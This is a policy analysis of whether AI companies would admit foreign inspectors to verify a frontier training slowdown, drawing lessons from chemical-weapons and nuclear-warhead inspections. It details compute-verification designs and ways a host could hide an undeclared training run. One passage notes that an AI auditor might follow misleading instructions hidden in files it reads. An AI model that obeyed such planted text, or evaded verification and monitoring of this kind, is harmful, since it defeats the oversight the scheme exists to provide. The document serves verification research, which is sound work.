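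The CMA made lost exports a central argument for the treaty. Its president, Fred Webber, wrote to senators that the industry exported $60 billion a year and stood to lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*. Senior executives from companies including Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Union Carbide also backed the treaty. The Federation's *Industry, business support CWC* reports that Webber told a Senate hearing the industry had started with many of the same worries as the treaty's critics and had tested the inspection rules "over and over again". *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) quotes a CMA executive who said senators were always surprised to learn that the chemical industry supported the treaty.

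Opponents replied that inspections would be expensive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* predicted heavy added costs for chemical companies and warned that even farm businesses using some fertilizers or pesticides might face inspections. Akzo had spent about $10,000 on its trial inspection, although industry representatives doubted that a real visit by foreign inspectors would cost the same. The Pentagon estimated $200,000 to $500,000 for a large, complex site with military or highly valuable commercial secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be too high, partly because it included equipment that a company would buy only once.

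The treaty would affect about 2,000 American companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. If each hosted a visit at Akzo's cost, the total would be $20 million. At the top of the Pentagon's range, it would be $1 billion, about a third of one percent of the $292 billion of chemical products the industry shipped in 1991. The total in any one year would be much lower, since most companies would not receive a visit. Even if Webber exaggerated somewhat, companies had good reason to think that staying out would cost more than inspections, as long as inspectors didn't leak a major secret.

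The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997. Companies lobbied so hard that year partly because they risked losing sales, but they had already supported a ban for almost two decades.

### Why drug companies said no

The main American associations of drug and biotechnology companies also supported the chemical treaty. A few years later they opposed routine inspections for biological weapons, so they can't have been objecting to arms inspections in general.

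The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain sites, allowed visits to them, and set up investigations of suspected violations. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, which represented the large drug companies, opposed routine visits and wanted inspectors to enter a plant only after a specific accusation and a vote to go ahead. Chemical companies, by contrast, had favored routine visits because these would reduce the need for challenge inspections, which imply that a company has done something wrong.

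On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He said it would not make cheating easier to detect and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The companies had been raising the concern about business information, but the government also wanted to protect its research on defenses against germ weapons. It might have rejected the protocol even if the companies had supported it.

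Drug and biotechnology companies had more to lose than most chemical manufacturers. In the 1980s a new drug took an average of 12 years and $194 million to develop, while a new pesticide took ten years and $25 million. For some biotechnology companies, the most valuable secret was a microbe they had bred or altered to make a product. Because microbes multiply, a thief could grow a whole stock from a sample too small to see. A drop of a chemical product does not give away the means of making it in the same way.

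Inspectors would also have learned less about weapons at biological plants than at chemical ones. A chemical arsenal takes tons of material, so inspectors can look for a gap between what a plant buys and what it sells. Comparing those quantities would prove much less at a biological plant, because a few germs can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, in the same tanks that make vaccines, and the operator can then destroy them. Companies could argue that they were being asked to risk their secrets for little gain in security.

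Finally, drug companies did not face a large loss of sales if Washington stayed out of the protocol, which may have mattered as much as the secrets. Some American drug companies already let British inspectors into their plants because they had to in order to sell certain injections and eye medicines in Britain. The British agency gave one to two months' notice and needed a company's permission to release any information. A medicines regulator is easier to trust than a team that might include inspectors from a rival country, but the example shows that drug companies would admit foreign inspectors when their sales depended on it.

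### Conditions to check in another industry

Two industries are too few to show which conditions are essential, and the biological talks might have failed for other reasons. But the comparison suggests that companies are more likely to accept inspections under the following conditions, each of which can be checked:

- They earn little from the activity that the agreement limits. Check how much of their revenue and planned investment depends on it.
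- They would look bad if they refused. Check whether large companies are willing to oppose inspections publicly and under their own names.
- They expect rules to come anyway and can still influence them. Check whether their government is committed to an agreement and whether their experts meet the negotiators regularly.
- Staying out would cost more than being inspected. Compare the sales they would lose with the cost of preparations, visits and likely leaks.
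- Inspectors can do their job without learning the most valuable secrets. Hold trials at working sites in which one inspector tries to steal secrets and the host tries to hide a violation.
- Their competitors face the same inspections. Check what share of the world's production capacity the agreement would cover.
- They are used to being inspected. Check which regulators already enter their sites and what those regulators may see. American chemical plants had years of visits from federal and state agencies.
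- The inspectors have a narrow job. Check whether the agreement limits what they may ask for and punishes leaks. Chemical companies still care about this: their global association, ICCA, argues that the treaty limits how far the OPCW may go in work such as advising on chemical safety.
- Their government will accept inspections of its own sites. Check whether the agreement covers military facilities that do the same kind of work, and whether the government has tried out the rules there.

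## Would AI companies let inspectors in?

Leading American AI companies say they want a way to slow frontier training together and to check that their rivals have slowed too. In their statements, none offers to admit foreign inspectors, and no company is publicly known to have accepted any. Supporting a mechanism is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to admit inspectors, because it requires almost nothing of a company until someone designs the mechanism and asks to inspect its data centers.

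### What the companies have said

Among AI companies, Anthropic has gone furthest toward committing to a verified slowdown. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, warns that AI systems may soon design their own successors. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if systems existed to verify a slowdown and other developers at or near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". It has promised to help build the verification systems.

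Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic cites the INF Treaty as evidence that states can verify limits on a complex technology. That treaty put resident inspectors at factory gates, but the company does not say whether it would accept inspectors at its own sites.

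OpenAI's position is similar but vaguer. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, call for an international organization that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". A month earlier, OpenAI had backed a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Such a body might one day send Chinese staff to American data centers, but OpenAI hasn't said it would let them in. Altman and Pachocki also list an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals, even though that is the technology most likely to make a slowdown necessary.

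On 28 July, employees of several companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support international work on technology and rules that would let the world control how fast AI systems take over building better AI. More than 1,300 people had signed by 4 August, according to Congressman Gottheimer's statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks governments to prepare for a slowdown and does not ask anyone to slow down now.

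The signers are a small share of the workforce. In an early count, 546 worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of each company's staff. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names. But those who gave their names include some very senior people, among them Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Altman also said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, so the letter wasn't purely a staff revolt.

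Other large developers have committed themselves to less:

- **Google DeepMind.** In July its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body that AI companies would fund. It would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. His model was FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. In private he also compared the body to the IAEA, according to a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, 凤凰网's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026). Only the IAEA sends inspectors across borders, so the two comparisons imply very different bodies. Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman in August, and Google's spokesperson praised his work without adopting the plan.
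- **Meta.** Its chief scientist and its director of alignment and risk signed the July letter, but the company did not join OpenAI and Anthropic in the endorsements that thezvi quotes.
- **xAI.** This company, now part of SpaceX, was the one conspicuous absence among the signers, according to thezvi.

Chinese companies' positions are unclear. thezvi names no signer from a Chinese company, which is unsurprising for a letter addressed to Washington and doesn't mean they would refuse inspections. But Anthropic's condition requires developers in several countries to stop, so American support alone would not satisfy it.

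### What a company could lose

Inspectors might expose weights, methods or customers' data, and each leak would do a different kind of harm.

A rival that stole a model's weights could run the model without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards with some further training. The damage would be immediate but would fade as better models appeared, and the rival would still need chips to serve the model to many users.

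Stolen training methods harm a company more slowly and for longer. Suppose a secret technique halves the computation needed to train a model of a given quality. A rival with 100,000 chips could use it to train as though it had 200,000, on every run, until the technique became common knowledge. An inspector could also memorize the technique, so searching inspectors for drives at the exit would not help. Companies would probably worry about this most at resumption, when every competitor starts training again at the same time.

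A leak of customers' data mainly harms people outside the AI company. A hospital's patient records would do little to help a rival build a better model, but a foreign intelligence service might want them. The hospital could sue, or move to a provider that foreign inspectors don't visit. A company whose weights leak can train a new model, but it can't make leaked medical records private again.

Inspectors might also learn things investors would pay to know, such as when a company planned to release a model or how much of its computing power stood idle. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in the spring of 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement they propose would impose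 costs on industry and financial markets.

AI Frontiers replies that much of this information already leaks. Researchers move between companies, publish their work and describe breakthroughs in internal chat, and states can bribe staff or break into networks. The Office of Technology Assessment made the same point about chemical plants, where bribing an employee was easier than corrupting an inspector. The reply is fairly convincing for methods, which researchers take with them to new jobs, but weaker for weights and customers' data, which don't leave just because an engineer does. Spies also have to work in secret and gather information piece by piece, while inspectors under the AI Frontiers plan would have a legal right to search nearly everything.

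### Whose permission would inspectors need?

Up to three kinds of business can share one data center. The developer trains the model, the cloud operator runs the building and the chips, and the tenant rents the chips. Google is a developer and a cloud operator. Anthropic is a developer and, in most places, a tenant. A hospital that rents chips to run someone else's model is only a tenant.

In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighboring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the deal. Inspectors would need xAI's permission to count chips or install power meters at Colossus 1, because xAI controls access to the site, and Anthropic's permission to see the training code. If Anthropic agreed to inspections but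 xAI refused, inspectors could not enter. Anthropic would also want to keep xAI's staff out of the room while inspectors examined its work, because xAI is a competitor.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100 chips was operating worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory together used perhaps 15% of the world total. These five developers have more computing power than any others, yet they probably used less than half of the total. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, especially for Google and Meta.

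More than 8 million H100-equivalents were therefore doing something else, such as ranking social media feeds, running freely available models or serving smaller AI companies. In principle, 8 million could form 80 clusters of 100,000, each able to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Most of these chips are scattered and busy, so nobody could use them all that way. But an inspectorate that visited only the five leading developers would miss enough computing power for many forbidden runs. Inspectors would also need access to cloud companies, their tenants, and chip owners who have never trained a frontier model and took no part in the debate about a pause.

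The leading developers' share of the world's computing power may grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. Inspectors would then deal with fewer developers, but they would still need consent from the owners of the data centers those developers rent.

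### The access outsiders already have

AI companies already let some outsiders, including the US government, examine their models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* says the company was among the first to reach such an agreement. An executive order in June added a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft, which the White House delayed after industry objected, had proposed 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

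Companies are under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. That same summer, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. The terms of the review are also secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the White House to publish them.

Companies hand some of their most valuable products to government testers before release. But the testers work for the companies' own government, and they study what a model can do. They don't count chips or check what else a cluster ran, so a developer could submit one model for testing while secretly training another.

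Under the European Union's AI Act, American companies must answer to foreign officials. The European Commission can demand documents about powerful general-purpose models, evaluate the models and ask for their source code. OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and says it was the first American company to do so. Meta refused to sign it in 2025. American developers have a reason to cooperate because they want to sell in Europe, just as the drug companies that let British inspectors into their plants want to sell in Britain. But China would have no reason to rely on the Commission's findings about an American training run, because the Commission is a market regulator in a bloc friendly to the United States and is checking one company's compliance with European law.

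In June, OpenAI proposed federal rules that would build on Illinois's audit law, SB 315, and on laws in California and New York, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI also wants the federal rules to override state laws on the same risks. An audit under a state law may get a developer used to outside scrutiny, but it doesn't give another country the right to choose the auditor, read the findings or enter a data center.

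Sponsors of the three states' laws asked for something closer to verifying a slowdown. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier developers to immediately negotiate a shared limit on their pace that third parties could verify.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord, which sets no limit on pace. The accord calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

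The AI labs have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

These auditors will look inside the companies, which is more than a model tester does. But each company hires its own auditor, who assesses whether the company's safety controls work. An auditor could therefore find excellent controls at a company that was training far above an agreed limit. Amazon and Microsoft, which house much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing, did not sign the accord. It could still help a later inspectorate if it leaves behind good records and people who know how to check them.

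### Would a pause protect the leaders' lead?

Critics suspect that leading companies favor a pause because they would be ahead when it began. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning it wants safety rules to slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this. Its June statement came days after it filed for a stock market listing, and some observers wondered whether the statement was advertising. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

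The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, objects that Anthropic uses its best model for its own frontier research while keeping others from doing the same. He says a company that sincerely wanted to slow the frontier would give everyone else access to its top model and stop using it for that research itself. He is arguing that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its stated aim, though he doesn't want a slowdown himself.

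Whether a pause protects the leader depends on where governments set the limit. Suppose the leader has trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and its nearest rival has used 3 × 10²⁶. If the agreement bans new runs above 10²⁶, the rival can't match the leader by training a larger model, and the leader keeps selling the best one. If the limit is 10²⁷, the rival can catch up while the leader can't train a larger model. In its statement, Anthropic worries about the second outcome, saying that a badly designed slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up.

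Anthropic can also reply that it asks every leading developer, including itself, to stop under the same conditions. Senior staff at Meta signed the July letter too, although Meta was spending heavily to catch up and would gain little from freezing the companies' current ranking. And a leader that cared only about its lead would be unlikely to want inspections, because it has the most valuable methods for inspectors to see. Agreeing to inspections is therefore a better test of sincerity than agreeing to a pause.

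Critics can also point to Anthropic's record. In February 2026 the company dropped a promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead. This reasoning is consistent with Anthropic's June position, which also depends on others stopping. But the reversal shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when competition gets harder, so a promise to admit inspectors would be much more reliable if the law required it.

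In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused because, as Lawfare explains, none could be confident that the others would follow. Companies may also need their governments to lead for legal reasons. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

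### How AI companies compare with chemical companies

AI companies meet few of the conditions that helped chemical companies accept inspections:

| Condition | AI companies in early December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| They earn little from the limited activity | Frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic | No |
| Refusing would look bad | Two companies endorsed the July letter, but others stayed out | Partly |
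| They expect rules and can influence them | They have influenced American rules, but no government has committed itself to foreign inspections | Partly |
| Staying out would cost more than inspection | This depends on what a company that refused would lose | Unknown |
| Inspectors can do their job without learning the main secrets | They can count chips this way, but can't review training code | Partly |
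| Competitors face the same inspections | No agreement covers anyone yet | No |
| They are used to inspections | Governments test their models, and the accord's auditors are only now due | Barely |
| Inspectors have a narrow job | Proposals range from counting chips to reading internal messages | Unknown |
| Their government accepts inspections of its own sites | Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered this | No |

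The AI industry differs most from the chemical industry on the first condition. American chemical companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban cost them no sales. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and investors expect its next models to earn more. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a halt, but customers would have less reason to pay a premium for them as competitors caught up.

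The fourth condition could outweigh the first. A chemical company whose country stayed out of the treaty would have lost some exports. If resumption depended on inspections and governments enforced the rule, an AI company that refused them could not train its next frontier model at all. Anthropic's rent for the Colossus sites is up to $15 billion a year, or about $41 million a day. The Pentagon's highest estimate for inspecting a complex chemical site, $500,000, would cover less than 20 minutes of that rent. Even if inspecting an AI campus cost a hundred times as much, the expense would hardly affect the decision. Companies would weigh the lost training against the risk of leaks.

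AI companies would probably accept chip counts and power meters well before they let a foreign official read their code. They would also have good reason to insist that Chinese competitors and the large cloud companies face the same checks on the same day.

Chemical companies held their trial inspections years before the treaty was finished, with inspectors from their own countries. An AI company could do the same now, without waiting for an agreement with China. It could ask one American team to look for a hidden training run and another to steal as many secrets as possible during the inspection.

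## Can inspectors be kept from taking weights and algorithms?

Governments have good reason to fear that inspectors will spy, because the United States gathered intelligence through United Nations inspections in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. UNSCOM relied on governments for experts, equipment and intelligence.

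### Spying through the inspections in Iraq

In early 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages from Saddam Hussein's security services, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. UNSCOM, the UN inspection body, had asked for the help. The United States reportedly gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. American officials blamed Iraq for the overlap between intelligence on its weapons and intelligence on its regime, because the same organizations guarded both.

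Newspapers, citing sources in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, also reported that this intelligence had helped Washington choose targets for airstrikes on Iraq in December 1998. The administration confirmed the interception but, according to Arms Control Today, did not confirm that the intelligence was used to choose targets.

In March the Washington Post described another operation. American technicians had installed equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. According to the Post's unnamed official sources, they had also hidden antennas in it to pick up transmissions between Iraqi commanders. *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that in the Post's account, unlike in the confirmed operation, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas and the information they gathered had nothing to do with banned weapons.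 The White House and the State Department declined to comment directly. Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor denied knowing about the operation.

The reports badly damaged UNSCOM's credibility, but they were not the only cause of its collapse. Iraq had already stopped the inspections in August 1998 and the monitoring in October. Arms Control Today's *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* links UNSCOM's end to Iraq's refusal to cooperate and a widening split in the Security Council. Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM, and the spying charges strengthened its case. According to TIME, some American officials suspected that Annan's senior staff had leaked the story to get UNSCOM abolished.

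A UN panel that reviewed the inspections in March 1999 still wanted them to continue and, if anything, to be more intrusive. But it recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. An AI inspectorate would find this advice hard to follow because independent experts are scarce. Using UN employees also would not have solved the antenna problem, since the Post's account concerned equipment. A country that admits AI inspectors would have to check both the people and whatever they install.

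### What an inspector could carry away

Inspectors can take more as their access increases, and they can take some of it in their heads:

| What inspectors may see | What they could take | Could a person remember it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | The country's computing power and where it is | Yes, in outline |
| Power readings | When a site is busy and when a big run starts | Yes, in outline |
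| Logs | Customers' names and signs of a coming release | The most useful parts |
| Code and training data | Training methods, and the files themselves | The methods, but not the files |
| Staff and internal messages | Plans, and which experiments failed | Yes |
| Weights | The whole model | No |

Weights are easier to guard than methods because they contain far more data. A trillion-weight model contains 16 trillion bits. Cankaya's 2026 draft design, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, argues that engineers could much more easily keep hidden transmissions below a few thousand bits per second than eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, sending the weights would take about 500 years, while sending a 1,000-word description of a training method, about 50,000 bits, would take less than a minute.

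An expert who understands a method can remember it, without transmitting anything during the visit. Even a single fact can be valuable, such as which of two promising approaches a competitor tried and abandoned. If a rival company starts using the method a year later, the inspected company will struggle to prove that an inspector leaked it, because the rival could have discovered it independently.

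Secrecy agreements and exit searches therefore protect methods poorly. It is safer to give inspectors an answer to their question without ever showing them the methods.

### Information barriers from nuclear inspections

Nuclear engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. To verify that a country is dismantling a real warhead, inspectors have to measure it, but the measurements could reveal its design. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) found that fear of such leaks had kept warhead checks out of practical use for more than fifty years. It says a good method should accept real warheads, reject fakes and reveal no secrets.

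An information barrier is a layer of electronics or software that takes the secret measurement and shows inspectors only "pass" or "fail". *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) explains how inspectors could obtain a warhead to use as a template. They would arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen missile site and select a warhead from a missile on active duty. The barrier would then report whether later warheads matched the template.

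Some inspection designs avoid recording the secret at all. Suppose a beam of neutrons passes through a real warhead, and 400 reach one detector while 700 reach another. Before the test, the host secretly sets the first detector's count to 600 and the second's to 300. A real warhead brings both totals to 1,000, so the inspectors see identical numbers and learn nothing about its shape. A fake of a different shape makes the totals uneven. The inspectors randomly choose which set of detectors to use for the template warhead and which for the warhead under test, so the host can't adjust one set to suit a fake. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of this idea on simple test objects.

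Both sides also have to trust the equipment. The host has to make sure it won't store or transmit secrets, and the inspectors have to make sure nobody has tampered with it. These aims conflict because examining the equipment closely gives the host a chance to alter it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes the compromise in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly taking it apart while an inspector watched, and kept it in storage between visits.

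Digital information barriers are especially hard to check because their chips may contain millions of parts too small for X-ray images to show. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier built without digital chips. Its circuit has about 500 parts, each large enough to test or X-ray, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The circuit counts neutrons in two agreed time windows and discards everything else. A sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness hides the true values. The circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for a real warhead, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake.

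This is still a proof of concept. Kowitt and colleagues have not worked out how both sides would certify the parts, or how to check the detector and cables connected to the circuit.

AI inspectors could use equipment that reports only pass or fail, but it couldn't be a simple circuit, because re-running part of a training job takes AI chips, and one H100 has about 80 billion transistors. Chipmakers have tried to build protection for code and data into the chip itself. The H100 has a protected mode, called a secure enclave, that can hide code and data even from the machine's owner and issue a signed statement of which software is running.

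An enclave hides the model well only if both sides trust everything inside it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which proposes using enclaves for safety audits, says this includes the operating system and several other layers of software. Under its proposal, each participant checks every layer and releases data only if all the checks match. China would also have to trust the American company that designed the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found enclaves better suited to checks on a single chip than to full frontier training runs, because the protection did not yet work reliably across a whole cluster.

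### Recorders that keep only fingerprints

Another approach lets each side rely on its own equipment. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a recorder on every data line between a data center and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The recorder turns each batch of traffic into a digital fingerprint, which would expose any later change to the data.
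2. Inspectors receive the fingerprints, and the host keeps the traffic itself.
3. A splitter in the optical fiber gives the host a copy of everything the recorder sends to the inspectors, so the host can check that it contains only fingerprints.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random, and the host has to produce the matching data in a secure facility.

Inspectors would learn little from the fingerprints alone beyond roughly how much traffic the site handles. Neither side has to trust a chip made by the other, though both have to trust the splitter. In its simplest form, the splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The arrangement also needs guards and sensors to make sure that no data leaves by another route.

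The recorder's main purpose is to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the building. It would monitor the data cables as the inspectors at Votkinsk monitored the factory gate. It doesn't directly show what the chips are calculating.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) puts the upfront cost of the taps at less than 0.01% of the data center's, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. The host would also have to store the traffic or be able to reproduce it exactly. A single 100-gigabit-per-second line running at full capacity carries about 32 petabytes a month, as much data as 16,000 copies of a trillion-weight model.

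Nobody had built the recorder when Cankaya and colleagues published the design in June 2026. They thought a small team of engineers could make a demonstration device in a few months. The design works best if each training run stays at one site, because if developers spread a run over several data centers, the recorders would have to cover the very busy lines between them.

### Re-running work on computers both sides trust

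Inspectors can use fingerprints to confirm that the host hasn't changed its records, but they have to re-run some of the work to check whether the records are true. It is difficult to do that without exposing the host's secrets.

Cankaya's system overview suggests building at least three small clusters in a sealed room inside the host's data center. One would belong to the host, one to the inspecting state and one to a third party. Each would receive the same data and repeat the same work. A result would leave the room only if all three agreed, and the host would see every outgoing message. Confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

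Under this arrangement, inspectors would see an agreed result but not the model, the code or customers' requests. Each side has to trust its own cluster and the walls, wiring and guards around the room. The room might hold only three racks, so it would be much easier to guard than the whole site. But it has to be much more secure, because it would contain a rival's computer working directly on the host's weights. According to the overview, leaking even a few bits could matter.

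The two sides would also need a procedure for handling mismatches, which could result from cheating, a software fault or a damaged chip. If inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they dismissed too many, cheating would become safer. The overview leaves this problem mostly unsolved.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that small clusters both sides could secure still needed to be built. Exact matches are also difficult to get because tiny rounding differences change the result. Cankaya reports that inference can be re-run exactly if the operator records details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. One critic commented that keeping every part of a training system exactly repeatable would slow legitimate work and push it toward unmonitored sites. Cankaya defended the method for inference but called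 training a different problem, and suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until training checks were ready.

That order suits a halt that lets inference continue better than it suits an agreement to resume training.

A mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof might eventually remove the need for the rival's computer by letting the host prove that it ran a calculation correctly without showing the weights. The proofs are slow. In one test cited in the overview, a graphics chip needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Checking only a random sample of requests makes the method more practical. By Cankaya's estimate, 100 chips producing proofs could check enough requests in a day to show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of the inference on a 200,000-chip cluster broke the rules. But the estimate is for a small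 model and does not cover training.

### Inspectors who take out only a finding

Inspectors could start without any of this equipment. They would leave their devices outside, read files on the host's premises and take away only a report in an agreed form. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests combining interviews with searches of files and computers under international warrants. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might have to approve each search.

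These rules protect files, but they can't stop inspectors from remembering what they learn. The host has to trust inspectors not to repeat it, and the inspecting state has to trust that the agreed report includes everything important. The host could reduce the risk of leaks by limiting the questions inspectors ask. Cankaya also suggests choosing inspectors from different backgrounds who would keep watch on one another.

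AI systems could do some of the inspectors' reading. The overview describes a design called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer questions about them only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits, so 1,000 replies would reveal no more than 2,000 bits. The host could also erase the auditor's memory afterwards, which it can't do with a human expert.

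Even a single answer from an AI auditor could give away a valuable secret if the question was whether a company used a particular method, so both sides would have to approve the questions in advance. They would also have to trust the auditor, which might raise false alarms or follow misleading instructions hidden in the files. Human inspectors are ready for this work now but remember too much of what they see. Nobody has shown that AI auditors, which could remember less, are reliable enough for a treaty.

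### The hardware pilots

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is one of two companies trying to turn some of these ideas into working systems. It is building a pilot that combines network recorders with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026). It is also working on power analysis and on ways to confirm that a computer's memory has been wiped.

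Lucid Computing is installing monitoring equipment on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute in Europe, where the chips will keep doing their normal work. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says the first system will check where the chips are, how they are used and which model they are running. The institute's own security team will attack the system using a test plan that Lucid won't see in advance. Lucid and the institute have promised to publish the results, including failures. The project is due to last 18 months.

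Neither company's description includes results from a complete system. The closest published result comes from Kimpson's November test of a current probe on a single H200, which Amodo hosted. It measured how well the probe detected training, but not how much else an inspector could learn from the readings.

Lucid's targets include estimating computation from power use to within 10% and detecting when chips have moved. Lucid also plans to measure unintended leaks, but none of its published targets limits how much a verifier may learn. A company deciding whether to admit a rival's inspectors would want to know that limit as much as the detection rate.

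Lucid says the pilot is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is unsolved, and Lucid expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices and the checks on their installation. Amodo's assessment of the field, which Lucid cites, rated the security of servers used for re-running and the physical security of sites as "not on track", and attack tests on re-running had not started.

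Harack and colleagues argue that early research could reduce the cost and security risks of verification. IFP, a US think tank, has recommended building a fully verifiable data center. Such a data center would be a more useful test than a few racks, especially if Chinese engineers could also examine the equipment.

### Could rivals steal the secrets anyway?

An AI Frontiers commentary argues that governments don't have to wait for these protections, because Whole-Lab Inspection would expose little that a rival state couldn't already steal through bribery, hacking, or spyware hidden in hardware. It predicts that a country racing ahead would leak its methods until its rival caught up.

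Some evidence suggests that AI companies are easy targets. The Washington Times (2024) reported that investigators from the consultancy Gladstone AI had found minimal security at AI laboratories, with researchers running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. Those findings are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about security today.

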